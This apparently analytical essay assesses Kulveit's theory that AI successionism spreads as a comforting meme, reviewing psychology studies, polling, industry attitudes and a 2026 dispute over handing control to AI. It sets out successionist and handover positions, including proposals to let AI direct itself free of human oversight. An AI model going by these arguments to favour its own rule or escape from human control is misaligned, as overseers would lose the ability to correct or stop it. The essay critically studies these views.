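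Sleegers and colleagues worry that dissonance theory is becoming impossible to disprove, though they don't claim to have disproved it. Their reason is that people can relieve dissonance in many ways, such as deciding that the matter is trivial, so an experimenter can explain away almost any result. Kulveit's explanation has the same weakness. An engineer could relieve the tension by quitting, playing down the risk, moving to a safety team or embracing succession, and Kulveit could fit any of these responses into his account afterwards.

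### The flood that did not come

The flood cult that Festinger and his colleagues described in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is the best-known example of people under shared strain inventing a comforting story and then spreading it. Kulveit doesn't cite it, but his theory depends on groups behaving like this, particularly when they dread catastrophe or cling to a belief, such as faith in progress, that events seem to contradict.

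The cult doesn't seem to have behaved this way. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and compared the researchers' notes with their book. According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit until the prophecy failed. Kelly found that the group's leader, Dorothy Martin, and her followers had been recruiting for months by then. They had written to magazines, announced a book and pressed visiting teenagers to believe they were among the 144,000 people the aliens would save. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group broke up.

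The researchers also helped produce the events they became famous for describing. One of them, Henry Riecken, had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". When no flying saucer arrived, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a member who had lost his job over his beliefs, followed him out, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his faith had returned. Martin then wrote the message explaining that the group's goodness had called off the flood.

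Laughead does sound like a man who has sacrificed too much to let himself doubt, and Riecken took his words as confirmation of the theory. But Laughead was answering a feigned plea from someone he revered. Studies of other groups don't support the book's claim either. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prophecy did not lead to more recruiting and often led to less.

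*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a defence of the theory, points out that Festinger predicted failed believers would become more fervent only under five specific conditions, and that thousands of other findings support dissonance. Losing this case therefore doesn't refute dissonance theory in general, but it removes the most vivid reason to think that a strained group will seek and win converts, which is the claim Kulveit most needs.

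### Getting used to what has arrived

The evidence is better for his claim that people embrace whatever looks bound to happen. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin reports three studies of people's opinions just before and just after a change took effect. She surveyed 29 people in San Francisco before the city banned plastic water bottles and 50 the week after, and the later group liked the ban more. Before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, she asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in those places. When she asked again, the 121 who answered two days after the ban remembered doing less of it there than they had first reported, while the 127 who answered two days before the ban did not revise their answers. (The sample sizes come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.)

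Her largest study, the only one whose analysis she registered in advance, followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days after the inauguration, nearly twice as many had become more favourable to him as had become less favourable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The shift seemed to happen because his presidency had started to feel real.

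These results are relevant to the fear of being on the wrong side of history, and perhaps to sadness at obsolescence. They have little to do with the builder's dilemma, because the smokers were not responsible for the ban. Their timing also differs from Kulveit's account. Everyone already knew that Trump would take office, yet opinion improved further once he did. If people respond to AI in the same way, the larger change should come when machines take over work or decisions, not when an essay declares that they will. People can also mind something less without thinking it good, so Laurin's findings fit resigned acceptance at least as well as conversion.

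Laurin had found earlier that people rationalise what they feel stuck with, so stories of inevitability could still matter. But Laurin and colleagues also describe separate research in which people push back when their freedom is restricted. Someone who still sees a way to stop AI from replacing humanity might react to "you can't stop it" by trying harder.

### A weak antibody

Kulveit's main defence is awareness. He hopes that just knowing about the process can act as a "weak antibody", so that people will pause when they feel drawn to a surprisingly elegant way out of their worries about AI, especially one that makes them a hero. He also suggests spending time in nature, sitting with the feeling, and considering whether some of the tension comes from an unrelated anxiety.

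He offers no evidence that this works, and the experiments above provide little. Vaidis and colleagues, for example, excluded participants who had guessed the purpose of their study. That was sensible for their question, but it leaves open whether knowing about dissonance protects anyone from it.

A bigger problem is that the antibody would also weaken true beliefs. Kulveit told Ngo that a memetic explanation tends to weaken almost any ideology. Someone who joins a safety team to save the world has also found an answer that makes them a hero, so by Kulveit's rule they should pause too. Pausing to recheck the arguments is fine, but if people drop whichever belief feels good, they will end up with the beliefs that feel worst, which are no more likely to be true.

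### The counter-memes

Kulveit therefore also needs arguments. His appendix lists several counter-memes, ideas meant to make people less likely to adopt successionism. He considers them both true and able to spread. He wants them to survive progress in AI, so he rejects two popular defences. He thinks denying that AI can do much will fail as AI becomes more capable. He also thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally, and he expects AIs to argue against that denial on their own behalf.

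His first counter-meme is that humanity is far from its potential. He argues that people could become much wiser and cleverer, individually and especially collectively, and should do so before any handover to AI. A handover that such a humanity chose after reflection would be very different from a "handover to moloch", by which he means losing control to competitive pressures that nobody chose.

One reader thought this argument conceded too much, because a successionist can reply that he isn't calling for AI to take over now, only saying that it probably will one day and that people should prepare. The reader also thought it missed why most people object. Even if scientists proved that human intelligence had reached its limit, the reader guessed, most of us still wouldn't want our descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered. That seems right about people's motives, but "not now"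 is enough to oppose what AI companies might do in the next few years, and saying it doesn't require claiming to know what people should want in a thousand years. Another reader objected that AI is improving far faster than human biology or international cooperation. This may be true, and it is a reason to expect AI to advance further before we do, but the speed of its progress gives us no reason to trust it.

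Kulveit also accuses successionists of using a motte-and-bailey, a debating trick in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenger leaves. Here the modest claim is that some kind of succession might someday be desirable, and the bold one is that the kinds we will get if nobody intervenes are good. This is Kulveit's best counter-meme, because a person can accept every philosophical argument for the modest claim and still reject the bold one. It also answers the complaint that he concedes too much, since he concedes only the modest claim. The charge doesn't fit every successionist, though. Faggella openly doubts that an arms race would produce a worthy successor.

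Kulveit argues from consent that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main routes to succession are force and trickery. One critic replied that AI succession could still preserve humanity. That reply helps defend a handover, which people could in principle vote for, but not any plan in which humans die out. Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might come after them. This is in tension with his opening argument, because a wiser humanity would also be deciding for its descendants. He could say that a wiser generation would at least know what it was giving up, but then his objection would be more to ignorance and haste than to the lack of consent.

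He is least convincing when he says that claims to understand the "arc of history" deserve suspicion because every genocidal ideology has made them. He says elsewhere that a plurality of large ideologies make such claims in some form, so making one is weak evidence that an ideology is genocidal.

The most substantial reply came from a reader who said he did not work in AI and so lacked the temptations Kulveit describes. He argued that if extinction is a serious danger, powerful AI may be the best guard against losing all intelligence in the solar system. He thought humans would probably discover cheap ways to destroy themselves with or without AI, and that going without it was unlikely to delay this by centuries. A powerful AI could at least protect itself, and might choose to protect us. On this view, the choice is between a future in which some intelligence survives and one in which none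 does. Another commenter agreed, adding that we survived the Cold War mostly by luck.

The argument depends on a pessimistic guess about humanity without AI. The reader gives no evidence for this guess beyond the general idea that such discoveries are out there. He also counts the survival of AI as a consolation, but someone who doubts that machines can feel anything, or who mainly cares about people, has no reason to agree. Even on his assumptions, humanity might have decades to learn to build AI that protects people reliably, without giving up control to it.

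## Have succession ideas spread, and do they weaken efforts to align AI?

By December 2026, open support for replacing humanity still seemed rare. But among people who work on AI, support for handing control to a benevolent AI, or at least resignation to it, had become common enough that the head of one company publicly denied favouring it. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' conversations, and almost none of it compares one year with another, so it is better at showing where these views exist than how fast they are spreading.

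### Inside the industry

Samuel's report in Vox gives the most detailed first-hand account of committed successionists. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium in New York, along with people from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential.

Attending a symposium is weak evidence that someone agrees with its premise. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to this one to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella was right, people who disagree with Carson are a minority elsewhere in the country.

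Samuel also points to powerful people who are friendly to effective accelerationism. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Altman told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me". But people can want AI to be developed quickly without wanting it to replace humanity.

Elon Musk is harder to classify. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a post that Ginevra Davis quotes at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. In October 2026 Musk called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

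The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, takes this to mean that Musk has come to accept the successionism he once opposed in Larry Page. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets it more mildly, suggesting that he has changed his idea of success but still worries about AI safety.

An interview that Musk gave later that month supports the milder reading, since he sounds resigned to losing control of AI but is still trying to influence what follows. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he doubted that humans could stay in control of minds far beyond their own. He expected such minds to treat us roughly as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He still saw a danger to human survival, and wanted developers to give AI a love of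 truth and a curiosity that would lead it to value human civilisation. He said that nobody could stop the race alone, so he preferred taking part to watching.

Teslo thinks successionism is uncommon, though she has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be fine for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. She found handover much more widely accepted. An employee of a large AI company told her that he would prefer an outcome other than permanent rule by AI, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it much better than everyone dying.

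Commentators have since repeated an estimate by Teslo. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, she estimates that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety outside the labs hold some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among those with core jobs at the labs. The only basis Parekh mentions is her conversations with people in and around the labs. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay. Her estimate is an observer's impression, and "some version" appears to include both people who welcome rule by AI and people who only expect it.

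*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) gives the number as the share of the AI safety community that "supports handover". But the number covered only people outside the labs, and it counted those who were resigned to handover rather than those who supported it.

Williams also calls handoverism mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement aims to do as much good as possible and has supplied many AI safety researchers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls it the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles, though he adds that people don't always think it is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has rejected Ball's description, and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use monitoring to keep control of AI. People in these circles clearly take handover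 seriously as an option, but a reliable percentage would require asking a random sample of researchers separately what they expect and what they want.

### What the public wants

Americans in general are much less willing to give up control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 58% said they would push a button to stop it from advancing.

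Some of the 41% who did not reject a world run by superintelligent AI may have been unsure rather than in favour. On another question, about a world without work, 65% were opposed, 20% were in favour and the rest were unsure. The results are also more about handing control to AI than about human extinction. People who oppose being ruled by AI would presumably oppose dying out and being replaced by it even more, but that is an inference from these answers.

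This gap between the industry and the public fits Kulveit's prediction, though self-selection into AI jobs could also produce it.

### The November dispute

Handing power to AI became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Madison Mills's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). Mills reported that a common view inside Anthropic favoured giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. She also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's remark that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

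Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

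His distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but the boundary is unclear. An AI that decides which patients get a scarce treatment is doing a task but also exercising a kind of authority. If officials nearly always accept an AI's advice because it is better than their own judgment, they may stop making the decisions themselves even though they keep the legal right to.

Rival executives had been taking the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman,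 the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei's complaint about slogans.

Rivalry explains much of this dispute. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their offering price on the day of the dispute. Mowshowitz thinks the phrase "top AI executives" in the Axios report is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI, where Ball works. He found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, and doubted that the slide, which he traced to 2023, had gone through full corporate approval. Williams thinks that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One of them is probably co-founder Tom Brown, who according to Parekh said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff".

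An accusation can serve a competitor's interests and still be true, but we can learn little from the public statements about what anyone privately believes. Executives who know the polls have a good reason to denounce handover, whatever they think of it. The dispute does show resistance to the idea, since nobody in it defended human extinction and people competing for public favour evidently think that supporting human control is more popular. The only direct evidence in the dispute that succession ideas have spread is Mills's report about Anthropic's employees, which relies on unnamed sources and gives no numbers.

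### How the ideas could weaken alignment

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit says that successionist ideologies provide "moral cover for what would otherwise be recognized as evil". His motte-and-bailey charge adds that their defenders often present the kinds of succession likely to happen by default as good. He does not say outright that this reduces work on alignment, and he reports no measurement of such an effect. But his two claims suggest an argument:

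1. Making AI safe is costly. It can mean releasing a product later, or moving good engineers away from improving it.
2. People accept these costs because they expect them to make a terrible outcome less likely.
3. The outcome they mainly fear is that an AI nobody controls rules humanity or replaces it.
4. Somebody who comes to think that this would be good, or no great loss, sees less reason to prevent it.
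5. That person will accept fewer costs. If many such people build AI, or a few of them run the companies, the companies will take less care.

The fourth step depends on exactly what the person has come to believe. The benefit someone sees in a safety measure is roughly

benefit = (reduction in the chance of uncontrolled AI) × (value of the future with careful development − value of the future with uncontrolled AI)

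Suppose a company could delay a model to run safety tests. The delay would lose 1 unit of value, and most of the company's staff think it would cut the chance of uncontrolled AI by five percentage points. In the invented values below, 100 is a very good future and 0 is a worthless one.

| Attitude | Believed reduction in risk | Value with care | Value if uncontrolled | Benefit of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
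| Wants humans to stay in charge | 5 points | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Welcomes almost any AI successor | 5 points | 100 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Wants only a worthy successor | 5 points | 120 | 0 | 6 |
| Wants handover to an aligned AI | 5 points | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Thinks nothing can change the outcome | 0 points | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the person who welcomes almost any successor and the person who thinks nothing can be done would refuse the delay. An argument that uncontrolled AI would be worthless could persuade the first, but the second already believes that and needs evidence that safety work makes a difference. The person who wants a worthy successor has slightly more reason to delay than someone who opposes succession altogether.

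People who don't believe in successionism could also use it as "moral cover". An executive who wants to skip the tests for commercial reasons could cite a respectable philosophy to make the decision sound principled, and colleagues might object less. Judging by the polls, this justification would persuade few people outside the industry. Amodei evidently thought that even a reputation for supporting handover warranted a long public denial. The justification might work better inside a company where many people share the philosophy.

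### Approval, resignation and conditions

Approval of succession most obviously weakens alignment efforts when it extends to whatever AI emerges. The successionists Samuel describes think it would be wrong to align AI with human values, because they expect AIs to become our moral superiors. In the formula, they might assign a lower value to a future with human-aligned AI than to one in which AI chooses its own aims. The benefit of alignment would then be negative, and they would have a reason to oppose it even if it took no money or effort. A biologist at the symposium wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, and then wanted people to "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution.

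Successionists who want a particular kind of successor have more reason to worry about alignment. An AI that wiped us out to make as many paper clips as possible would not have the rich experience that Faggella hopes for. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* gives a more specific version, in which a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, replaces each human. This plan fails if the copies turn out not to have the character the commenter admires. Its supporters would need reliable ways to give an AI particular values and check that it has them, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to develop.

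Successionists would not need all safety work, however. Much of it aims to let people correct an AI or shut it down, which is less useful to someone who wants AI to rule once the right AI exists. They might therefore support research on giving AI good values while opposing permanent human oversight.

Resignation is harder to assess because people are resigned to different things. Someone who believes catastrophe is certain has no reason to work on alignment. Teslo's lab employee, by contrast, was resigned to rule by AI but still feared everyone might die. He had a strong reason to want a benevolent ruler, so his resignation could make alignment seem more important to him. It would mainly weaken his support for slowing AI development or stopping it before superintelligence.

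Teslo describes a similar combination in Tao Lin, who works on Anthropic's safeguards team. Lin calmly told an interviewer that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable, and that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI. Despite his fatalism about jobs, he still works on safeguards while helping to build AI.

Teslo told the New York Times that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Such people might welcome a law that slowed every company at once. Their attitude is closer to the resigned acceptance that one of Kulveit's readers expected than to the conversion that Kulveit describes.

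Supporters of handover usually make it conditional on the AIs being aligned. The blogger Scott Alexander defends handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh, Alexander finds it plausible that putting aligned AIs in charge would serve human interests best, and thinks almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. In Alexander's boldest version of handover, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is "fully aligned", and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

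Alexander's proposal may need more alignment work than keeping humans in charge. A society that has permanently handed control to an AI may be unable to recover from a flaw that a company might survive by switching the AI off. His condition therefore sets a very high standard of proof, and Teslo reasonably asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI meets it.

People might relax the condition even if they still care about alignment. The people judging whether it has been met would probably include companies that had spent fortunes on the AI and feared that a competitor would beat them, so they might be satisfied too easily. Once people expect to hand over control anyway, they may also put less effort into institutions and tools for keeping it.

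Companies could also drift towards handover without believing in it. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan for superintelligence. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build it. If he is right, the lack of a plan comes first, and some people may adopt handoverism afterwards to make sense of where they are already heading. That would fit Kulveit's account of why the idea appeals to them, but persuading them to drop it would then do little to change what their companies build.

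Statements like these show what people believe, or say they believe, but not how much less safety work they do as a result. Researchers could begin to find out by asking AI developers to make a series of choices between a longer delay and a higher risk of uncontrolled AI, and separately asking what they think of succession. If Kulveit's concern is justified, developers who approve of any successor should accept the least delay to reduce that risk, even compared with colleagues who do the same job and think the risk is equally large. Researchers could then follow the same people's decisions about projects and releases to see whether they match their answers.
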